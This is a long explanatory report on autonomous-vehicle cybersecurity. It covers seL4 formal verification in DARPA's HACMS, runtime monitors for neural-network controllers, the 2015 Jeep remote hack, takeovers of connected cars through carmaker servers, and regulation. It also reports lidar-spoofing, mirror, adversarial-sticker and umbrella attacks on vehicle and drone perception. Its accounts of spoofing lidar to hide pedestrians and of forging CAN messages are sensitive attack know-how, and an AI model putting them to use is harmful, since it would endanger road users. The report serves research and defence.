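The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means the kernel's C code can do only what its formal specification allows. Other proofs build on that specification. Authority confinement means no program can gain more access than the system's access policy allows. Integrity means a program cannot change data unless the policy allows it, and confidentiality means it cannot learn another program's data without permission. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program infers something about another from how long operations take. For one family of 32-bit Arm chips, the proofs extend to the machine code, so they do not rely on the compiler being correct.

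The air team also proved that the first rebuilt quadcopter's software is memory-safe, that it drops every message that is malformed or unauthenticated, and that every properly formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motor controller. The last property applies only to messages that arrive, because proofs about software can't prevent radio jamming.

The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, that the encryption was unbreakable, and that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. The theorems therefore do not rule out an attack by someone who has stolen an operator's credentials.

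The helicopter had weaker guarantees than the quadcopter. DARPA's claim that attackers in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there goes too far. The mission computer used an Intel chip, and Rockwell Collins acknowledged in September 2017 that the proof connecting the Intel version of seL4 to its C code still had gaps. The flight computer used a type of chip that seL4 did not support, so it kept a commercial operating system that had no proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

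No single proof covered a whole aircraft either. Klein and colleagues say that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security analysis of the complete system remained informal. Errors could also arise where components met. In one case, Ivory's compiler and the build tool, both meant to make the software safer, generated conflicting descriptions of the same data structure. One description gave a field 300 bytes and the other gave it 67. When a function cleared the field, it wrote zeros well past the end and crashed the program. Ivory was meant to prevent this kind of memory error.

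### What correct software can still get wrong

Even software proven completely correct can act on false information, which is a larger problem for autonomous vehicles. The helicopter's software has to determine whether the aircraft is on the ground, because it uses gentler control settings there. Boeing showed in a simulator that the helicopter can lose control if the software treats it as landed while it is flying. The air team generated a high-assurance version of this calculation, and it withstood an attack that caused an arithmetic error. But even an error-free calculation will give the wrong answer if its sensor data is wrong.

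Isolation also offers less protection when a vehicle depends on the compromised component. On the HACMS aircraft the camera was mostly a payload, so the team could let it fail. A robotaxi relies on its cameras to decide when to brake. Running the vision software in its own partition would stop an intruder there from rewriting the braking software, but the intruder could still make the car brake for a nonexistent pedestrian or fail to brake for a real one.

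Most vision software now relies on neural networks, which learn from examples and are hard to verify because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show, for instance, a cyclist. The designers of seL4, by contrast, could state precisely what a kernel should do when a program asks for memory. Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks. For a given image, they may be able to prove that the network's label will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out attacks that stay within that limit, but it does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal. It also does not show that the original label was right.

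DARPA addressed learned components, such as neural networks, in a later programme called Assured Autonomy. Its researchers combined analysis before deployment with monitoring during operation, and worked on safety cases that they could update with new evidence. During operation, a simple monitoring program checks the vehicle's behaviour and switches control to a simpler backup controller if the neural network's choices are about to take the vehicle outside safe limits. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, rather than the neural network itself.

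A monitor that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary must hand control to a backup while the aircraft still has room to stop. If the aircraft is flying towards the boundary at speed v, and the backup takes time τ to respond and then slows it at rate a, the aircraft needs a distance of vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must act at least 180 metres from the boundary. An engineer can prove that this rule works without knowing anything about the network, as long as the measured position and speed are accurate and the aircraft can slow down that fast.

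The HACMS helicopter carried a monitor of this sort, which rejected any uploaded route that crossed a rectangular boundary and made the helicopter hold position if it was about to leave the boundary in flight. During the February 2017 flight, Boeing's rigged camera software sent the helicopter a command to circle a mountain just outside the boundary, and the monitor stopped it before it got there. The monitor would not have acted if the false point had been inside the boundary. Because the monitor relied on the aircraft's own position estimate, a false satellite signal could in principle have caused it to enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

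A monitor for a car is harder to build because the limit it must enforce keeps changing. To keep the car a safe distance from a cyclist, the monitor needs the cyclist's position, which it cannot take from the network it is checking. It could use radar instead, but this would cause some false alarms. A cautious monitor will also stop the car more often, which gives attackers another way to stop traffic.

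DARPA has meanwhile continued to give machine-learning software more control. In July 2026, Military Embedded Systems reported in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that an AI agent had begun flying a modified F-16 in the agency's tests.

### The cost of proof and the use of seL4 since

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof of correctness has about 480,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, plus nine for research into the proof tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving the helicopter's original mission software correct would have taken about 96 person-years. This estimate is rough, since kernels are unusually hard to verify, but it explains why the air team proved the kernel correct and relied on isolation and a safer programming language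 for much of the rest of the software.

The software outside the kernel is still an obstacle. *The seL4 Microkernel*, a 2024 conference paper on military ground vehicles, notes that seL4 leaves out much of what developers need in a real product, and that proofs for the missing parts can be too expensive. The paper still presents the kernel as a foundation for vehicle electronics.

Extending the proofs to new chips also takes time. Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's proofs, announced functional correctness for 64-bit Arm chips in April 2024 and integrity in April 2025, then completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026 (Proofcraft 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. In June 2026 Proofcraft also finished verifying, for RISC-V chips, a version of seL4 that can limit how much processor time each program uses. Vehicles need this because a program that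 uses too much processor time can delay the one that steers.

AI that writes proofs could reduce the labour. A proof checker applies the same test no matter who wrote the proof, so engineers would not have to trust the AI. It is still unclear whether this has made verified vehicle software cheaper. Proofcraft's announcement of the 64-bit Arm result gives no labour figures comparable with the original 11 person-years. Even if proofs took less labour, people would still have to decide what the software should do and check that the assumptions hold in a particular vehicle.

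Proofs may be more useful to regulators after the first approval. When developers change verified software, a computer can rerun the old proof and find where it no longer works. The air team's tools similarly regenerated part of the safety case whenever the architecture changed. If an update opened a path for unencrypted commands to reach the motors, the safety argument would fail, and the developers would know before the vehicle flew. This comes close to the quick validation that the White House asked for in 2020, at least for properties that depend on software design. The regulator would still need evidence that the model matched the vehicle.

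HACMS produced open-source software, and its researchers studied uses in ground robots, satellites, weapons and shipboard control systems, although some of these studies produced only a report. DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits the programme's success for a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act that ordered the Pentagon to study formal methods. Even so, eight years after the helicopter's final demonstration flight, DARPA was still pressing the armed forces to use its secure software tools more widely, as Albon reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (2025).

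## Remote break-ins to connected cars

In July 2015, while DARPA's teams were still rebuilding their vehicles' software, Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive broke into a Jeep Cherokee that had none of those protections. They took over parts of it through the mobile phone network while Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist, was driving. ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015) reports that they were ten miles away when they adjusted the air conditioning, entertainment system and wipers, then cut the transmission so that the Jeep slowed to a halt.

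Carmakers had dismissed earlier demonstrations, including Valasek and Miller's attacks on a Ford and a Toyota, because the researchers had needed physical access to the cars. Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to answer that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. They compared many models and chose the Jeep because it had numerous wireless connections, a simple internal network and driver aids that operate the steering and brakes.

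### From the phone network to the steering

The Jeep's entertainment unit had a cellular connection, and other devices on the same carrier's network could reach it. Valasek and Miller used a flaw in the unit to run their own commands on its main processor. They could then read the car's position and change the radio, heating and display, but the main processor could not send messages to the driving controls. A second chip in the unit was able to send those messages, and it accepted an altered version of its software, which let them send messages to control units throughout the car.

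This last step worked because the internal network could not check who sent a message. A Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, is a shared line on which every control unit receives every message. Each message has an identifier for its subject, such as how hard to turn the steering wheel, but nothing that proves its source. Engineers designed CAN in the 1980s, when the manufacturer installed every device on the line and an outsider had to open the car to add another. Some of the Jeep's messages also carry a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message. A checksum reveals accidental corruption, but anyone who works out the formula can compute a valid one for a forged message, as Valasek and Miller did.

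Driver aids let forged messages control a car's movement. A car that parks itself must let a computer turn the wheel, so its steering unit accepts commands over the network. An autonomous vehicle relies on such commands for every manoeuvre.

The Jeep's design still limited the attack. Its indicators, locks and rev counter responded to ordinary messages, but stopping the engine or disabling the brakes took diagnostic messages, which mechanics use and which most control units ignore above roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour. Full control of the steering had the same limit, because the researchers first had to use diagnostic messages to stop the real parking module from sending its own commands. They put little effort into getting round this limit, but noted that an attacker might do so by forging the car's speed reading. The demonstrations showed that a remote attacker could cut a moving car's drive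 on a highway and could steer it or disable its brakes at parking speed, but they did not show steering at highway speed.

### Repairing 1.4 million vehicles

Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, learned of the first flaw in October 2014 and released a fix on 16 July 2015, five days before Wired's article. It announced a recall of 1.4 million vehicles about a week later. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), gives the estimated percentage of vehicles with a defect as 0 because the company had not accepted that the flaw was legally a defect. The company also wrote that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle and a long time. This fairly describes how the attack was developed, but the finished attack did not require physical access to the target vehicle.

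The mobile carrier removed most of the danger within days of the article by blocking long-range access. The software fix took much longer because owners had to install it from a USB drive the company mailed them, download it themselves or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38% of the vehicles had received the fix by late October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017. Mailing USB drives also carries a risk, because criminals could mail malicious ones to owners.

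### The weak point moves to company servers

An app that unlocks a car usually logs in to the manufacturer's server, which checks that the account is linked to the car and then sends the command over the cellular link. Because the car accepts commands from the server, someone who takes over an owner's account, or the server itself, can unlock it without finding a flaw in the car.

Researchers have found many such openings. According to Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, an attacker needed only the vehicle identification number to remotely lock, unlock, locate and start cars made by Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura. At Subaru, a flaw in a staff website let researchers unlock a friend's car without her receiving an alert, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Hack in Mom’s Subaru Starlink 4 Remote Control, Location, Personal Data* (2025). The opening may even be at another company.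 When the security firm Kaspersky audited one carmaker, it started with a contractor's public wiki, guessed some weak passwords and got into the contractor's issue tracker (ohsem.me, 2025).

In the most recent disclosures, on 7 November 2026, Shah and Curry (2026) described in *Hacking Two Automakers* how they had taken control of the login servers of two car companies earlier that year. They could log in as any customer on the affected systems. If that customer had a connected car, they could access everything in the owner's app, including the car's location, door locks and remote engine start and stop. Both companies used the same identity software, so the same weakness gave access to both.

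According to *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026), the weakness was that nobody had changed the documented default password on the software's administration console. A filter in front of the servers should have kept outsiders away from the console, but the researchers bypassed it. They then changed the login details on a test account, signed in through the normal app, and unlocked and started a car with its owner present. The owner's session stayed active, and the researchers could divert the app's notifications, so a real victim might not have noticed the break-in.

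Shah and Curry tested the complete attack only on American accounts and vehicles, although the servers also handled customers in other countries. The companies fixed the flaw about two hours after hearing of it. They asked to remain anonymous, so their customers cannot tell whether their cars were exposed.

A companion post, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026), described July 2026 research on one of these companies' Australian systems. The attack could start from a number plate. Public registration lookups link the plate to the vehicle's identification number, which leads to the customer's account. Programmers had left administrator credentials in code that a website sent to every visitor. The credentials were meant for a test system, but Shah suspected they would also work on the live one. Mascellino notes that Shah gives no date for a fix, and that neither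 post mentions malicious use or whether anyone checked for it.

Better vehicle software, even the formally verified kind from HACMS, would not have stopped these attacks, because the server identified the intruder to the car as the owner.

### What counts of vulnerabilities measure

A Swedish study suggests that these cases are part of a wider shift. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology classified 413 reported flaws in automotive software, dated from January 2022 to September 2024. They took the records from the US National Vulnerability Database and checked them against other sources. External applications, which include apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026). Chips and embedded software ranked second at 23.5%,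 and telematics, the equipment that sends data between car and company, ranked third at 14.8%.

Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that the external share is nearly three times what an earlier study found for 2010 to 2019. A change in classification could produce such a rise, but the Swedish team still found an increase when it applied the earlier study's method to the new records.

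The count depends on where people look for flaws and which ones they report. Anyone can download an app and study it at little cost, while testing a brake controller may mean buying a car, which probably inflates the external share. On the other hand, the national database mostly lists products that many organisations install, so a badly configured login server at one company may never appear in it. Basu told Öz that the findings cannot show what share of cars could be hacked. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

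Other samples give different figures. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, a January 2026 study, placed 49.5% of its vulnerabilities outside the vehicle, about three-quarters of them in cloud platforms. But an industry report described by SecurityBrief UK ranked Ethernet networks inside the vehicle as the most common of 14 entry points, with 25% of the vulnerabilities from one three-month period. An internal category can rank first when outside services are split into several categories. The evidence supports the claim that a large share of reported flaws lies outside the car, but no single percentage deserves much weight.

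### Unlocking a car and controlling it in motion

The November attacks let the researchers use the functions of an owner's app, which can also sound the horn and flash the lights but cannot steer or brake. This access could let a thief get into a car or a stalker follow someone. The Jeep attack reached the driving controls but required altering software inside the car.

A server intrusion could be more dangerous if the server can install software in the car or if the units it reaches are poorly separated from the driving controls. The 2026 paper *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* reports two successful multistage attacks on an entertainment system, one of them through a malicious app in the vehicle's app store. The paper describes forged commands to the brakes or steering as a likely consequence if the gateway to the internal network is also vulnerable.

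The break-ins described here involved ordinary cars, and none was a takeover of a driverless fleet. The Jeep recall also involved ordinary cars. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reports that Fiat Chrysler said at the time that no unlawful remote hack of its vehicles had ever occurred in the real world. Criminals have since caused trouble for drivers through company systems. SecurityBrief UK cites an incident at a Russian telematics provider that affected drivers directly.

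The difference between app functions and driving functions would matter less for robotaxis. An intruder with the same access as the dispatch servers or remote assistants could send many cars to one street, or stop them, without forging messages on the cars' internal networks. The onboard software should still brake for pedestrians, so stranding the cars would probably be easier than crashing them.

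### Separation and authentication

Basu recommends separating the driving systems from entertainment and other connected equipment. In the Jeep, the entertainment unit connected to both internal networks, including the one for the brakes and steering. A gateway between networks can pass only a short list of permitted messages, and a verified kernel can isolate programs that share a computer. An autonomous vehicle's driving software needs maps, destinations and sometimes advice from outside, so designers cannot cut it off completely. They can limit the commands it accepts, for example by letting a remote assistant approve a route but not steer.

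They can also add proof of origin to each message. SecOC, one of the protections mentioned in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025), adds a short code that the sender computes with a secret key, along with a value that prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. A classic CAN message holds only eight bytes of data, so a 24-bit code and an 8-bit counter would take up half of it. A random guess at the code would succeed about once in 17 million attempts. The code stops an intruder who lacks the key, but a hijacked unit that holds the key can still sign false commands.

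### Updates and intrusion detection

Over-the-air updates, sent through the car's wireless connection, avoid the two-year wait of the Jeep recall. To keep attackers from installing their own software the same way, the manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key before installing it. The car should also refuse old versions, since an outdated update with a known flaw still has a valid signature. A proper signature check would have stopped the second chip in the Jeep's entertainment unit from accepting altered software.

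Signing also concentrates the risk, because someone who steals the key, or gets malicious code into an update before the manufacturer signs it, can reach every car that accepts the update. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* warns that compromised software could spread to large numbers of vehicles this way. The update may also contain old flaws in code written elsewhere. The Swedish team scanned 20 open-source automotive projects and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made components that programmers reuse). An attacker cannot necessarily exploit a product that contains a vulnerable library, but the manufacturer needs an inventory of its components to find out. The 2025 study *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* applied automatic code scanners and component-inventory tools to open-source driving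 software.

Intrusion detection looks for behaviour that should not occur, such as a message that arrives twice as often as usual. The Jeep already had a simple version, which switched off collision prevention when the brake controller received forged commands to brake alongside real commands not to. The Toyota had acted on whichever message arrived more often. The Jeep's response prevented false braking, but it also gave an attacker a way to disable a safety feature.

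False alarms make a stronger response difficult. On a network carrying 1,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags one in a million will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes, too often for a car to make an emergency stop each time. A detector inside the car would have missed the November attacks, because the commands came through the proper channel. The companies would have had to notice the intrusion on their own servers, for instance when an administrator began changing customers' login details.

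### Disclosure programmes

Manufacturers rely heavily on outsiders to find these flaws. A disclosure programme gives researchers a contact, rules for testing and usually some assurance that the company will not sue them. Such a programme cannot guarantee a quick repair, but flaws in servers are easy to fix quickly. Subaru patched its system the day after the discovery, and the carmaker described in Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars* took about a week to fix its dealer website. Manufacturers also share reports of attacks through Auto-ISAC, an industry centre that the Department of Transportation has designated as a clearinghouse, according to Canis.

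AI could change the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Shah and Curry present their discoveries as their own work, so their case does not show AI finding flaws in vehicle software. But much of that work was reading app code and comparing server responses, and AI agents can do a lot of that. A manufacturer could run such agents on its own systems before release. An attacker with the same tools would need to find only one flaw the manufacturer had missed, and cars that still need a dealer visit for a fix would stay exposed longest.

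### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The European Union makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a new car. UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars there since July 2024, requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the process it uses to find and handle threats from design until long after sale. The manufacturer must then show the approval authority that it applied this process to each type of vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through company servers. A companion, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

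Regulation 155 leaves most technical choices to manufacturers, many of which follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard. Engineers using it list what an attacker might target, rate the possible damage and the feasibility of each attack, and decide which risks to reduce. They repeat the analysis as new threats appear.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. According to Nordqvist's summary, NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary and recommends layered protection, priority for safety-critical systems, quick detection and designs that allow recovery. But NHTSA can use its recall powers when a security flaw threatens safety. It opened an inquiry into the Jeep recall even though the inquiry's record showed no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only incident listed was the researchers' public demonstration.

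Supporters of voluntary guidance fear that rules will be obsolete by the time they take effect. Canis reports this argument about vehicle regulation in general, and describes disagreement in Congress over whether federal standards should require technology that can report and stop hacking. The argument is strongest against rules that name a particular technology and weaker against Regulation 155, which lets manufacturers change their defences as threats change. Compliance can still be expensive, especially for older designs. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car did not meet the regulation.

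The case for binding rules is that buyers cannot inspect a manufacturer's servers or software-update keys, so a company that neglects their security may lose few sales. A recall can force a repair only after somebody finds the flaw, but an approval authority can refuse a vehicle before it goes on sale. Recalls also work better for faults in the car itself than for problems with a server password, which a company can change in two hours.

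Approving a company's process is still weak evidence that a particular system is secure. A company could have a sound procedure for removing default passwords and miss one console. Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, tested the cellular links of a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck from the outside and found that fake base stations could hijack them. They argue that Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 assume such links are secure and resilient. A regulator could test that assumption by commissioning similar attacks on the cars and servers it approves, and repeating them after major updates.

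## Experiments that deceive vehicle cameras and lidar

An attacker at the roadside can mislead a vehicle without breaking into its computers, by using a laser, a mirror or a printed pattern. Lidars and cameras accept whatever light reaches them, and even formally verified software will act on the false information they produce. Researchers have done this in laboratories for about a decade, but they disagree about how often it would work on a complete vehicle in traffic. In one experiment a self-driving test vehicle ran into a dummy car, while in another only 2 of 30 attacks on production cars succeeded.

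### How a lidar measures a false distance

A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's trip to an object and back. The distance is d = ct/2, where t is the time until the echo arrives and c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. Light covers 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or 15 metres out and 15 back, so a false return that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real echo appears 15 metres farther away. By measuring in many directions, the lidar builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of everything that sent back an echo.

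To make the lidar report a phantom object, an attacker sends pulses timed to match the echoes a real object would return. The simplest way is to catch the lidar's own pulse and return a copy. If the attacker is at distance D, the copy arrives at least 2D/c after the lidar fires, where c is the speed of light, so the phantom cannot appear closer than the attacker. To put a phantom right in front of the car, the attacker must predict the next pulse and fire early, which requires a lidar with a predictable firing pattern. If the lidar shifts each firing by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, the phantom's points scatter over 15 metres of depth and no longer resemble a car.

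Hiding a real object needs less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with strong pulses, which is a form of jamming, although researchers usually call it spoofing too. The real echo still arrives, but the lidar normally records the strongest peak in each measurement, which now tends to be the attacker's. The points that made up a pedestrian end up at random distances, so the software no longer detects the pedestrian.

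A mirror can make a lidar detect an object where there is none, or miss a real one, without emitting anything. If a pulse travels 8 metres to a mirror and another 6 metres to a parked car, the lidar records a distance of 14 metres and places the car behind the mirror, in line with the original beam. A mirror that reflects the pulse away from the sensor hides whatever is behind the mirror.

### How a printed pattern changes a classification

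A camera-based classifier uses the pixels of an image to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. Many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in a score. Suppose 10,000 pixels affect the "stop sign" score, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves the score by 0.0005. Random changes to all of them mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. If an attacker chooses every change to lower the score, it falls by 5, a hundred times as much.

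A sticker covers only some of the pixels, so it has to change each one more than an attack that alters the whole image. It also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers therefore have a computer try a pattern on many simulated views and adjust it until it fools the classifier in most of them. An attacker without access to the car's classifier can develop the pattern on a public one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the car's classifier too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs made without inside knowledge consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

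### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Early lidar attacks worked only at close range. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) credits Petit and colleagues with creating the first phantom points by replaying a lidar's pulses from another position. Shin and colleagues then placed such points very near the victim, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). Until recently, no published physical attack had worked from more than 15 metres away or on a target approaching faster than 5 km/h.

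In a 2025 paper for the NDSS security conference, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to close that gap. They built a roadside device that follows a moving lidar and aims lasers at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a pedestrian, who stood two metres outside the lane for safety. Because a person was driving, the experiment could show only whether the detection software missed the pedestrian.

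The team used two recent lidars. One, the Hesai AT128, has pulse fingerprinting: it sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejects echoes with the wrong gap. Manufacturers added this feature to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many attacks. The team therefore adapted its attack on the AT128, using knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction. The table gives the share of measurements in which the software missed the pedestrian. The car was moving at 60 km/h during the attacks.

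| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The Livox result is strong. A car needs roughly 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so one that first detected a pedestrian at that distance would probably stop too late. The AT128 result is weaker than its 100% success rate beyond 40 metres suggests, because the software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack, and between 20 and 30 metres the attack made no visible difference.

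The researchers then tested a complete vehicle, a small development platform with an older Velodyne lidar. The open-source software Autoware drove it. At 5 km/h it normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV, but under attack it drove into the dummy. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

Low speed made the crash test harder in one way, because the attack had to last almost until contact. A car that brakes from 60 km/h within 20 metres decelerates at about 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate a vehicle moving at 5 km/h stops in 14 centimetres. At 60 km/h, an attacker can end the attack 20 metres before the collision but has to keep the lasers on a target moving at nearly 17 metres per second. Sato and colleagues succeeded at each task separately, but their test site was too small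 to try both at once on a car driving itself at road speed. The test vehicle detected obstacles with its lidar, and a robotaxi that also checks its cameras and radar might have stopped.

### Sign attacks on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, from the same conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested laboratory camera attacks on four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024, which they did not identify individually. They drove each car at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Stickers on the sign were meant to hide it from the car. The team recreated three published attacks and developed each on two public classifiers. Because not every car reads both kinds of sign, there were 30 combinations of attack, classifier, car and sign, and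 the team tested each three times.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the same car and the stop sign. A run counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, so the experiment tested the whole sign-reading system but not whether a car would run a stop sign.

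Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low rate is that many cars store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Stickers can hide a sign from such a car only if they work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are n such moments, and the stickers work with probability p at each, independently, the attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each moment has the same chance p. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, hiding a sign succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while faking one almost always works. The true gap is smaller, because successive camera frames resemble each other and the moments are therefore not independent. Still, when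 Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks to account for this memory, some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

Memory cannot fully explain the results, however, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the one car that the stickers fooled did store them. The patterns may have transferred badly from the public classifiers to the ones in the cars. If so, an attacker who extracted the software from a particular model could do much better. The cars' memory also makes showing fake signs a more promising attack than hiding real ones, but none of the 30 combinations included fake signs.

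### Mirrors and umbrellas

Two other experiments changed how a whole vehicle moved. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) set up mirrors beside a test vehicle with a roof-mounted Ouster lidar and drove it at less than 8 km/h. One mirror arrangement hid a traffic cone. In another, mirror tiles costing about $60 reflected the lidar's pulses onto the side of the vehicle, so the lidar detected a phantom obstacle where the vehicle was about to turn. The Autoware driving software braked for it. The attacker needs no electronics and does not have to aim at the vehicle, but the mirrors must be in place before it arrives, and the phantom depends on the path it takes.

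The second experiment involved drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each image and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size, because a shrinking box normally means the person is moving away. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the box is half as tall as it should be, the drone flies to half its former distance. As it gets closer, the camera captures the pattern in more detail, and in the best designs the box shrinks further.

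The umbrella drew the drone within reach every time in tests on four tracking models that the team had full access to, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. For safety, an experimenter carried this drone by hand and moved it as its software would have. The team also demonstrated the attack on three commercial drones whose software it did not know: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. These drones either flew close enough for someone to capture them or crashed.

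### From a fooled component to a fooled vehicle

Tests on a single component, such as an image classifier, can overstate an attack's effect because later steps in the control cycle may filter out the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets had no effect on the complete driving system. Tracking software can keep following an object when the detector misses it for several frames, and a planner may brake for an object even if it is mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues, who traced attacks through each stage of driving, conclude that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the software gives the lidar priority over other sensors and the attack continues uninterrupted at close range.

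Component tests can also make an attack look weaker than it is. When Xie and colleagues tested umbrella patterns on tracking models they were not designed for, the more transferable patterns averaged only 13.1% on a strict frame-by-frame measure. The commercial drones still flew closer to the umbrella, because each small error moved the drone and gave its camera a better view of the pattern in the next frame. A car that has already recognised a stop sign has no such feedback loop, and one correct reading can defeat the attack.

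Even a test on a whole vehicle can be weak evidence. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to steer a car to a place the attacker chooses. In its physical test, a toy-sized car followed another on an indoor track, and the lead car had a phone screen on its back. The following car drove itself in response to its camera images, which a test on recorded data cannot reproduce. But it had only one camera, while a road car typically has several sensors, a map and other traffic to deal with. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

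How realistic these attacks are therefore depends on the attack and the vehicle. Roadside lasers and mirrors have deceived complete vehicles, though only slow-moving ones running open-source software. Stickers meant to hide signs have mostly failed on production cars, but they worked every time on one model, so the 6.67% average success rate understates the risk for its owners.

### Randomised pulses and raw signals

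Random pulse timing is a good defence against phantom objects that an attacker can create only by predicting the lidar's next pulse, and newer lidars commonly have it. It does little against flooding the sensor, which requires no prediction.

Sato and colleagues tested fingerprinting against an attacker who knew about it. Flooding defeats a fingerprint when two of the attacker's pulses happen to have the right gap between them. In a laboratory, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points from two Hesai lidars with fingerprinting, while an attack adapted to fingerprinting removed at least 96% within the area it targeted. Outdoors, the adapted attack hid a car 12 metres from one of these lidars 98% of the time for 15 seconds. Ordinary flooding was enough to defeat a third lidar with fingerprinting, from Livox. Manufacturers could use more complicated fingerprints, but these need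 more pulses. Adding laser power for them may endanger people's eyes, and spreading the same power over more pulses shortens the lidar's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose making a fingerprint harder to match by varying the relative strength of the two pulses in a pair as well as the gap between them, which requires no extra pulses. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and the receiver can check it. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements were correct under attack, compared with none with the defence off. The team applied the check afterwards to recorded data from two separate scans, and tested only the older flooding attack. The researchers expect an attacker to find it very hard to match gap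 and strength together, but have not yet tried an attack designed to do that.

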